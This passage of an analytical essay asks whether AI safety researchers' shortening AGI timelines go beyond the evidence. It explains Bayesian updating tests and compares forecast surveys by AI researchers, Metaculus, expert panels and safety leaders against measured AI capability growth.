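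Later documents also drew on conversations and internal documents. Levin took his estimates of decision importance from a conversation with Greenblatt, and 80,000 Hours based its announcement on a longer internal strategy document. One commenter on Ord's Forethought essay wrote that it was hard to separate deference from the rest of his thinking, because his views came from talking to a wide range of people. He thought deference made his median somewhat later but also raised his probability of very early arrival. If conversations can have both effects on one person, readers can't tell from a count of forum posts which way they moved everyone else.

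Forum votes are weak evidence of what readers believe, because people also vote for posts they find useful, brave or well written. The Effective Altruism Forum copy of Kokotajlo's question had 19 points, and the 80,000 Hours announcement had 228.

Funding is even harder to trace, and people who were involved disagree about it. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* presents the charge that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, held badly mistaken timelines, and that these beliefs controlled funding and crowded out better beliefs. The main example is a 2020 report by its researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the median date for AGI about 30 years away. One commenter replied that the charge seemed very wrong as a description of 2022, and doubted that Open Philanthropy had much control over other people's timelines. Another replied that critics of the charge underestimated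 how influential the report had been.

If the charge is correct, funding favored work based on long timelines in the same years that the best-known forum posts were urging people to act on short ones, so the posts are a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed. Grant records could help settle how the money was divided. They would be less useful for explaining why, since a grantmaker who expects AI in 2028 and one who gives that a 15% chance but considers the scenario neglected could approve the same project.

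## How to tell whether a change in belief goes beyond the evidence

Forum posts and grant records can't settle whether the leverage argument changed anyone's credence, because they contain no estimate of how far that credence would have moved anyway. An *unexplained shift* is the part of a change in stated credence that new evidence, passing time, changed definitions and changed respondents do not account for. Roughly:

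unexplained shift = total change − (evidence + time + definitions + respondents)

Suppose a survey's average estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 rises from 20% to 45% over three years. In that time, the organizers adopt an easier definition of AGI, which adds 8 points. People who join the survey give higher estimates than those who leave, which adds 5, and three years passing without AGI subtracts 3. Together these changes account for 10 of the 25 points, leaving 15 to be explained by new evidence. If AI progress over those years justified a rise of somewhere between 10 and 18 points, there is no clear sign of an unexplained shift.

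Asking the same people the same question removes the effects of changes in definitions and in who responds. Otherwise, the average can change even if nobody has changed their mind. For example, if five forecasters say 10% and five say 40%, the average is 25%. If three of those who said 10% then stop answering, the average rises to 31%.

It is hard to tell how much of a change in belief the evidence justifies, because people who disagree about how AI works will also disagree about how much a new result should change anyone's beliefs. Researchers can partly avoid that dispute by checking whether a person's credences fit together over time, or by comparing people who had the same evidence. Even a clear shift that the evidence doesn't explain wouldn't show that the leverage argument caused it, since deference, fear or error could have the same effect.

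### What passing time does

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.9ᵗ, which falls to one half at:

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

Her median is therefore 6.6 years away. A year later, if AI hasn't arrived and she has learned nothing else, her median is still 6.6 years away, so the date she names is one year later. Her view of AI hasn't changed, though someone comparing the two dates might say that she has become more sceptical.

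Meanwhile, her probability of arrival by a fixed date falls. At the start, the chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. After one year without arrival, nine of those years are left, and the chance is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. A commenter on *Is Metaculus slow to update* worked out the same case with a ten-sided die rolled once a day for ten days. If a zero never comes up, the chance of seeing one by the last day falls from 65% to 61%, 57%, 52% and so on, in steps that grow until the chance drops from 10% to 0% on the last day.

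A forecaster who keeps naming the same date as time passes is shortening her timeline. If her median was 6.6 years away and she repeats the date a year later, she now implies a yearly chance of about 12% instead of 10%. If she still gives that date after five years, she implies about 36%. She may have good reasons for the increase, but she needs some even though her published date hasn't changed.

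The one-year delay is special to a constant and known yearly chance. In general, if F(T) is the probability she originally gave to arrival by date T, then after reaching date t without arrival and without other news she should give:

P(arrival by T) = (F(T) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to two views of AI, one implying a 20% chance of arrival each year and the other 2%. Her median arrival date is 8.3 years away. If a year passes without arrival, her credence in the faster view falls slightly, to 45%, and her median is then 9.9 years away. Her median date has moved about two and a half years later in a single year. By contrast, someone certain that AI will arrive between 2030 and 2034 learns nothing from its absence in 2027 and should keep her date. Working out how much of a revision is due to passing time therefore requires the forecaster's whole earlier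 distribution, not just her median.

### Revisions in a known direction

The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states that a rational forecaster's present probability must equal the average probability she expects to hold after seeing new evidence. If she expected her probability to rise on average, she would already have reason to raise it. The forecaster with a constant 10% chance each year follows this rule. Over the next year, she has a 10% chance of seeing AI arrive, which would raise her probability to 100%, and a 90% chance of not seeing it, which would lower her probability to 61.3%. The average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 61.3%, or 65.1%, which is her present probability.

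The writer Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to people who become much more worried about AI each time a company releases an impressive new model. Their reaction makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But if they already expect the next release to frighten them, they should be more worried now.

The rule constrains only the average revision, so one direction can be much more likely than the other. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who put Emmanuel Macron's chance of winning the 2022 French presidential election at 60%. She would expect that the next piece of news would probably favour Macron and raise her forecast a little, say to 63%, but that it might go against him and lower her forecast by more, say to 54%. If the favourable news is twice as likely, the average of her possible new forecasts is still 60%. A long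 run of small revisions in one direction is therefore weak evidence of irrationality.

Someone who gives early arrival a low probability should usually see that probability decline slowly, with occasional large rises. Years of steady increases from a low starting point are therefore somewhat surprising. But many rational forecasters would see such increases if AI really were coming soon, because most of the evidence they met would support early arrival.

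A rational forecaster's probabilities and mean arrival date should not drift predictably, but the median can, and forecasters usually publish medians. If AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median moves one year later in each year it doesn't arrive and 5.6 years earlier if it does. On average, a rational forecaster's median therefore moves about four months later each year.

### The belief-movement test

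In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) found a way to test whether someone changes her mind too much without having to judge the evidence she saw. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in her credence. They measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is her credence, which is greatest at 50% and zero when she is certain. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so the more she changes her mind on average, the more certain she must become on average.

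The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

When the forecaster's probability is p, the factor 2p − 1 is already fixed, and by the rule above she expects q to equal p on average. The expected excess is therefore zero at every step, whatever kind of news is coming.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the probability that two fair coins both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement (the sum of the squared changes) is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, and the movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

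Suppose a forecaster's credence that AI will arrive by a fixed date rises from 10% to 30%, falls to 20%, then rises to 50%.

| Credence | Squared change | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

She has changed her mind repeatedly, for a total movement of 0.14, and her uncertainty has risen by 0.16. The fall in uncertainty is therefore −0.16, and the excess movement is 0.14 − (−0.16) = 0.30.

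One such path doesn't prove that a change in belief went beyond the evidence, because the equality holds only on average. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% can reach 50% up to one time in five. If she reached it more often and the event then happened half the time, its probability would have been above 10% to begin with. Augenblick and Rabin show that when a rational forecast starts at 10% and runs until the outcome is known, its total movement exceeds 1.64 at most 5% of the time. If the outcome became known tomorrow, the final jump from 50% would add 0.25 to the path above, for a total of only 0.39.

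The usual remedy is to pool many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the standard statistics, which would take more than twenty paths like this one. Those paths also need to be reasonably independent. A thousand people forecasting AI by 2030 all react to the same releases, so their paths contain much less information than forecasts of a thousand unrelated events.

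Some excess movement is also normal. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people forecasting 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, movement was about 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. A similar excess among AI forecasters would suggest that they overreact or forget earlier evidence as other forecasters do, and the leverage argument wouldn't be needed to explain it. Random errors in reporting a credence also add movement, though Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain their result.

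A more awkward limitation for this question is that the test picks up movement towards 50%, so an unjustified rise in credence increases the measured excess if it starts below 50% and reduces it if it starts above. A rise from 20% to 50% gives an excess of 0.18, while a rise from 60% to 80% gives −0.04. If the leverage argument pushed everyone towards expecting early arrival, pooling sceptics with people who already expected it could partly hide the effect.

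The test is also unsuited to series of dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if we don't know how uncertain a person was, any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some rational person. A forecaster whose expected date jumps from 2040 to 2030 and back might have been overreacting to the evidence, or might have been very uncertain about the date.

### Overstatement that never changes

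The mistake is even harder to detect if someone confused her decision weight with her credence before anyone began recording her forecasts. If the researcher whose 20% credence in early arrival became a 50% decision weight did this, she raised her odds from 1:4 to 1:1. Evidence that should double the odds would then move her from 50% to 67%, while it would move a correct forecaster from 20% to 33%. Both would have responded properly to that evidence. Her recorded forecasts would match those of a rational person who started with a higher credence, so they may not reveal the mistake.

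Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started with a credence of 60% when 50% was correct. With 100 forecasts, their test gave a positive result about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected from rational forecasters. A simpler test for drift in one direction was positive 52% of the time, but it also needed many forecasts.

A single outcome gives some evidence about which forecaster was right, but leaves plenty of room for doubt. Suppose one researcher gave AI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date and another gave it 50%. If AI doesn't arrive by then, the first researcher had given that outcome an 80% chance and the second 50%, so the evidence favours the lower forecast by 1.6 to 1. If AI does arrive, the evidence favours the higher forecast by 2.5 to 1.

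### Predictions that separate the explanations

If the leverage argument makes people more confident that AI will arrive early, those who use it to plan careers or make grants should shorten their timelines more than equally informed people who don't. New evidence and the passage of time should affect both groups alike. A larger shift in the first group could have another cause, however. Their timelines may already have been shortening when they adopted the argument, as Kokotajlo's were in 2020, and they may spend more time with people who expect AI soon. To check for these causes, researchers would need each person's credence from before they adopted the argument and some record of whose opinions they were hearing.

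The hypothesis also predicts that people will be reluctant to lengthen their timelines after slow progress. A forecaster who has built her plans around 2028 would react fully to a surprising success but explain away a disappointing year. People who are simply slow to change their minds would underreact to both. To measure the difference, researchers could ask her in advance what her credence would be if AI passed a stated test within a year, and what it would be if AI didn't. They could then judge her later revisions against her own answers.

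Psychologists disagree about how common such asymmetry is. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, participants revised their beliefs less after bad news than after good news, although a Bayesian calculation implied they should do the reverse. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* defends a similar finding against critics who suspected it was a statistical artefact. But *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* found no significant difference between reactions to good and bad climate news, and *Risk attitude and belief updating* found none when people received signals about their own relative performance.

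It is also unclear which way the bias would push AI forecasters. Someone who fears early AI would see slow progress as good news, so ordinary optimism would make her quick to lengthen her timelines. The same optimism would make someone whose career plans depend on AI arriving early slow to lengthen hers. A marked reluctance to lengthen timelines would therefore be better evidence for the leverage hypothesis if it appeared mainly among people with such plans.

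If people emphasize early arrival to motivate others, the dates they give in public should also be earlier than the ones they give in private. That gap alone would be evidence about what people say rather than what they believe, since someone can exaggerate in public and keep an accurate forecast to herself. The fear of looking silly, which worried Cotton-Barratt, could narrow the gap by making public dates later. If people come to believe what they say in public, the gap will close just when the argument has affected their beliefs most.

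### A comparison-group design

Debating competitions are close to an ideal experiment because organizers assign experienced debaters a side at random, so those arguing for a motion have, on average, the same initial opinions as those arguing against it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. After fifteen minutes of preparation, before anyone had spoken, the debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side. They also thought their side was more likely to win the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference.

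The answers went to the researchers, who rewarded accuracy with a better chance at a cash prize, so the debaters had little reason to pretend. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. They remained after an hour of hearing the other side, and raising the prize from €5 to €50 didn't reliably reduce them. They arose partly because debaters gathered more arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for that imbalance. Someone who spends a year listing reasons why 2028 matters could make the same mistake, but the size of the effect may be quite different, because a debater's task is to persuade and a planner may have no one to persuade.

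An experiment on AI timelines would first ask participants privately for their probabilities on several precisely defined questions. Researchers would then give everyone the same summary of recent evidence and randomly assign half to write a career or funding plan for advanced AI arriving by 2029, and the other half to write one for arrival around 2040. Each plan would explain why work on that scenario has high leverage. Everyone would answer the original questions again after writing their plan, and again several months later.

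Suppose both groups start at 20% for arrival by 2029, and the early planners end at 29% and the late planners at 25%. The four-point difference is an effect of the assignment, since the groups saw the same evidence and started from the same average. But we can't tell how much of it comes from early planning raising one group's estimate and how much from planning for 2040 lowering the other's. A third group that read the evidence but wrote no plan would help to separate these effects. The researchers would also need to pay for accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two, because a prize for correctly forecasting 2040 gives people little incentive today.

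Detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation with 80% probability would take about 250 people in each group. Two groups of that size would require nearly half of the roughly 1,100 people who work full-time on AI safety. If researchers accounted for people's initial answers, and those had a correlation of 0.8 with their second answers, about 90 people in each group would be enough. Researchers could also recruit well-informed people from outside the field, though those people may have less at stake in the answer.

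Without random assignment, comparisons are much less reliable. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand warn in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that standard study designs in research on such reasoning often undermine claims about cause. Two groups can react differently to the same report because they began with different beliefs or trust different sources, even if neither is reasoning from its wishes. Matching planners and non-planners on their earlier credences would reduce this problem. Also matching them on access to AI companies would reduce it further, since people inside those companies may have seen results that others haven't.

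Spending an afternoon writing a plan in the experiment is very different from building a career on one, so a finding of no effect would be weak evidence about people who have done so for years. For them, the best available comparison probably comes from an organization that adopts the argument on a known date. If its staff had recorded private forecasts beforehand, researchers could check whether those forecasts changed more after the decision than the forecasts of similar people elsewhere, and whether the two groups' forecasts had followed similar trends until then.

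## How surveys and forecasting platforms moved

AI researchers' main forecast date moved nearly two decades earlier between 2016 and 2024, which suggests that the leverage argument was not the main reason timelines shortened. Researchers are a rough comparison group for the safety community because they follow AI closely, but most of them don't choose their work by asking which arrival date would give them the most leverage. If the argument were the main reason, the safety community's dates should have moved earlier while the researchers' stayed about the same.

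### AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys' main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second question is about full automation of labour, which requires machines that could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

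The table below gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50%. The 2016 survey's date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the dates for tasks in the first two surveys, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the third. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its dates appear in a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

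| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Years away | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter, but six of those years were the time between the surveys. The date then moved twelve years earlier in little more than one year. (Grace and colleagues report thirteen, which implies a revised 2022 date of 2060.) ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts for narrower milestones also moved earlier. In AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results, the date for fully automating the job of AI researcher was 25 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

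The overall shift is larger than the dates suggest because time has also passed. If researchers had believed throughout that AI had the same chance of arriving each year, their median in 2024 would still have been 45 years away, in 2069, but it was 2042. On that simple model, their estimate of the yearly chance rose from about 1.5% to 3.8%.

Changes in who answered could explain part of this. AI Impacts invites recent authors each time rather than following the same people, and the response rate was 21% in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had been less likely to open the survey, though they acknowledged that Grace's team had taken steps against this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys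 may also attract researchers optimistic about their field. Either bias would make the dates too early in every round, but it would produce the trend only if it had grown stronger over time. The falling response rate is consistent with that.

The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that an analyst has to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers give AI a 90%, a 40% and a 35% chance of arriving by 2047. Their average is 55%, so a forecast based on the average passes 50% before 2047. Their median is 40%, so a forecast based on the median passes 50% after 2047. Using the same method in each survey round reduces this problem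 more for the trend than for any single date.

In a smaller, more recent poll, conducted in the first nine days of October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would match a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said such AI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. That puts the median within about five years, even though 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. This doesn't show that the median fell from 2042 to about 2030, because the sample is small and the milestone is easier than AI Impacts'.

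### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the two wordings appears in all four surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of Grace and colleagues' paper, describes one difference in how respondents reached the two questions. Those asked about occupations first gave dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't. The question's instructions excluded jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, so those jobs shouldn't account for much of the gap. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts still considers the reason for the gap unclear.

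From 2016 to 2022, the date for tasks came two years closer, while the date for occupations moved 26 years further away. Researchers are unlikely to have become both more and less impressed with AI, so changes of this size in the occupation date may mean very little. The shift since 2022 is better supported because it appears under both wordings (17 years for tasks and 66 for occupations).

Comparing across surveys is riskier still. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier poll, first published in 2014, in which the median expert expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom used a different definition from AI Impacts and asked different people, so the similarity between their result and AI Impacts' 2047 doesn't show that experts' views stayed the same for a decade. Within AI Impacts' own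 series, the date moved a great deal.

### Metaculus

Metaculus lets forecasters revise their answers whenever they like, so changes in their views can show up within days. One of its questions is about when a "weakly general" AI will pass a short list of tests. Another, which 80,000 Hours cited in 2025, is about the first general AI system and adds harder tests.

Metaculus' forecast dates moved earlier fastest in the spring of 2023, at one point by a year every month. The largest drop in AI Impacts' surveys came in the same interval. The Metaculus forecast for general AI later began to move further away. It was around 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026, when the forecast for weakly general AI was August 2028.

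The forecast moved from 2031 to 2032 over nineteen months. Under a constant yearly chance, the passage of time alone would move the date by about that much, so the change doesn't mean that forecasters had become more sceptical. AI advanced quickly during those months, but forecasters who already expected fast progress had no reason to move their dates earlier when it came.

Metaculus forecasters are a poor comparison group for the safety community, because anyone interested in AI risk can join and many people in the community cite the platform's forecasts. Those forecasts are more useful for checking when opinion moved.

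### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. Its first large exercise on these subjects was a 2022 tournament. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants.

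Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

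The experts' forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition newspapers could easily leave out. Multiplying that 50% by the median 80% chance of arrival this century gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which is about 60% without the condition, so the unconditional chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

The questions are also about what panelists will say. This caused a mistake in the panel's first report, which gave experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the world of 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after criticism. An expert might answer 23% because she thinks rapid progress has that chance and everyone would recognize it,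 or because she is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid.

The panel's best evidence about changing beliefs comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question twice, about nine months apart. They estimated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of the participants raised their estimate by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

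This comparison is mostly unaffected by changes in wording or respondents, though people who left the panel may have differed from those who stayed. Informed people outside the safety community came to expect modestly more from AI. The question asks about AI's importance at a fixed date, so this shift can't be converted into a number of years.

### Effective altruists, LessWrong readers and safety leaders

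The safety community has no survey series as long as AI Impacts'. In late 2025, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asked in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do now. The median answer was 2035, and about 15% of voters chose 2030 or sooner. For the singularity, which the poll loosely described as explosive or unpredictable change, the median was 2038.5.

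The poll's author had matched two of the questions to a 2023 LessWrong survey, whose medians were 2030 and 2040. The poll's median date for AGI was five years later than the survey's, probably because the two forums have different readers and not because the community's timelines lengthened while AI was advancing quickly. The author suspected that effective altruists who work on AI were more likely to vote and had shorter timelines than the rest. The poll's medians are also coarse, because voters could choose 2032 or 2035 but nothing between.

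*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from a better-defined group, 59 attendees of the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security, who responded in February 2026, before the meeting. They gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. About 22% gave at least even odds by 2030. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had excluded physical work, and one of them said the difference would be one to three years.

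Readers disputed whom the survey represented. One estimated that the guests reflected only about 30% of thinking about AI safety and the gravest risks, and objected that organizers had invited people partly for agreeing with a cluster of ideas and then polled them. An organizer accepted that the meeting's purpose had shaped the guest list, but thought the reading material had less effect than the critic implied, since many attendees had probably answered before seeing most of it. Another reader observed that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety. Any survey of the field's leaders will therefore tend to underrepresent that view, even if it chooses fairly among them.

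Even within this group, attendees whose median was 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later medians leaned substantially towards spending less. This could be because beliefs about dates determined priorities or because priorities influenced those beliefs, and a single survey can't distinguish the two.

### Forecasts beside the capability record

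The next table sets the forecasts from each period beside METR's time horizon, the most convenient measure of AI progress for this comparison. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The forecasts concern different milestones, so the dates in the middle column are comparable only within the same series.

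| Period | Median forecasts | What AI systems could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI researchers, every task: 2059 | ChatGPT came out in November, after the survey |
| 2023 | AI researchers, every task: 2047. LessWrong readers: 2030 | Time horizon of about 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| End of 2024 | AI researchers, every task: 2042. Metaculus, general AI: about 2031 | About 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early in 2025) |
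| Second half of 2025 | Effective Altruism Forum poll: 2035 | About 3.5 hours (GPT-5). Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| First half of 2026 | Safety leaders: 2033. Forecasting Research Institute's experts: 2050, if by 2100 | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, general AI: October 2032 | |

METR later found that a modelling choice had inflated some recent time horizons by up to 20%. It also considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long, so the last entry is only a lower bound. Horizons are much shorter when models must succeed more often. The longest task that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of the time was about 3 hours.

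Horizons measured on well-specified software tasks may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. It adds that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish, and that success on benchmarks doesn't always make workers more productive.

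Even allowing generously for these problems, AI progress between 2022 and 2026 gave people good reason to revise their timelines. It is much less clear how far they should have revised them, because the table contains no rule for converting hours of software work into years until AGI.

The evidence from late 2026 is even harder to interpret. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a sharp change of mood afterwards, as many people who had expected the worst dangers in about a decade began to talk about the next few years. Two weeks after METR's report, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) ran under a headline in which experts said that superintelligent AI might arrive the following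 year.

Mother Jones took its opening quotations from some of the most alarmed people in the field, and it reports that the consensus even among them was that extreme risks were a few years away rather than a few months. Neither article is a survey, so they show that prominent people changed their views but not how far the median view moved.

A survey question from before METR's report gives some idea of how surprising its findings were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. That would be a threefold acceleration across the field. METR estimated about a twofold acceleration at a single company, which didn't settle the question, but anyone who had given the larger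 acceleration only 8% should have raised that probability.

### What the researchers' shift explains

AI researchers, Metaculus forecasters and the institute's panelists all came to expect more from AI, and the first two groups changed their forecasts most between 2022 and 2023, just after AI visibly improved. The simplest explanation is that they all saw what the new systems could do and revised their dates. The leverage argument isn't needed to explain this general shortening of timelines, so any effect it had on the safety community would have to be a shift beyond the one these groups shared.

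Researchers weren't completely isolated from the safety community, though. They read the same newspapers, and public warnings about AI became much more common in 2023. If some researchers changed their forecasts because safety advocates sounded worried, subtracting the researchers' shift would also remove part of the effect we want to measure.

The groups' dates are far apart, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the question was worded. The safety leaders' median of 2033 is nine years before the researchers' date for every task and 65 years before their date for every occupation. The leaders were also asked about jobs, but only 90% of them, which is a much easier threshold to meet if the last few jobs are the hardest. The leaders' median is 17 years before that of the institute's experts, who were asked at almost the same time. The experts' definition of AGI excludes physical work,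 which should make their date earlier, but it also requires better performance than that of most professionals and the agreement of a majority of the panel.

Some of this gap may exist among AI researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at leading companies that AI would cause explosive growth. AI Impacts probably surveys too few company researchers, because the companies publish less and less at the conferences it samples from. Many safety researchers work at these companies or talk to people who do, so their forecasts might be closer to those of company researchers than to the published median. If so, the reason could be that company researchers have better evidence or that they share the same enthusiasm.

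Access to evidence became more unequal in 2026. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic before writing their November report, and Anthropic redacted the most important data. Of the 25 interviewees, 17 had expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. If the best evidence is private, people inside a company who shorten their timelines more than professors do may be responding correctly to evidence the professors can't see. The comparison between groups is therefore most informative for 2022 and 2023, when the main evidence was products that anyone could try.

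There is better evidence that the safety community's timelines shortened sooner. Kokotajlo's were already shortening in 2020, while the researchers' date was still 2059 in 2022. He and his colleagues may have noticed earlier what larger models would be able to do, but they were also discussing leverage at the time, so either could explain their early shift.

The groups' timelines may have been closer in 2016. Toner recalls a post from that year that took 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. In AI Impacts' survey of the same year, researchers on average gave a 10% chance that every occupation would be automatable within 20 years, also by 2036. The post's figure was a minimum and its milestone was different, so the comparison only weakly suggests that the safety community has moved further since. A reader of Toner's essay warned against assuming that everyone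 else's views had changed at all. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them.

Whether one group moved further also depends on how one measures the distance. Between 2022 and 2024, the researchers' date for AI to do every task went from 37 years away to 18. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of safety researchers went from 15 years away (2037) to 7 years away (2031) over the same period. The researchers' date moved 17 years and the safety group's only 6, so the researchers seem to have changed their minds more. But both groups roughly halved their expected wait. If each forecast assumes a constant yearly chance, the researchers' estimate of that chance rose from 1.9% to 3.8% and the safety group's from 4.5% to 9.4%. Each about doubled, and the safety group's rose by more percentage points. Evidence that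 doubled everyone's estimate of the yearly chance would produce this pattern even if the leverage argument had no effect.

New members could also move the safety community's median forecast. At least 700 of the field's roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 had joined since 2022. If they all joined because they expected AI soon, the median forecast in 2025 would be a newcomer's, even if every veteran had kept the same forecast since 2022. AI research has also gained many newcomers, who may have been drawn by the success of language models and so may also expect more from them.

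### Being right afterwards

Most of the forecasters outside the companies underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The clearest case is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

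When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that any model could complete 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours. The same experts thought AI was as likely as not to reach 8 hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes 1.4 doublings. Even at one doubling a year, which is much slower than METR's long-run average, AI would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027.

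In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared a wider set of forecasts with eighteen months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He also found that he had underestimated progress in his own forecasts of March 2025, which appeared in an article that many readers had dismissed as hype.

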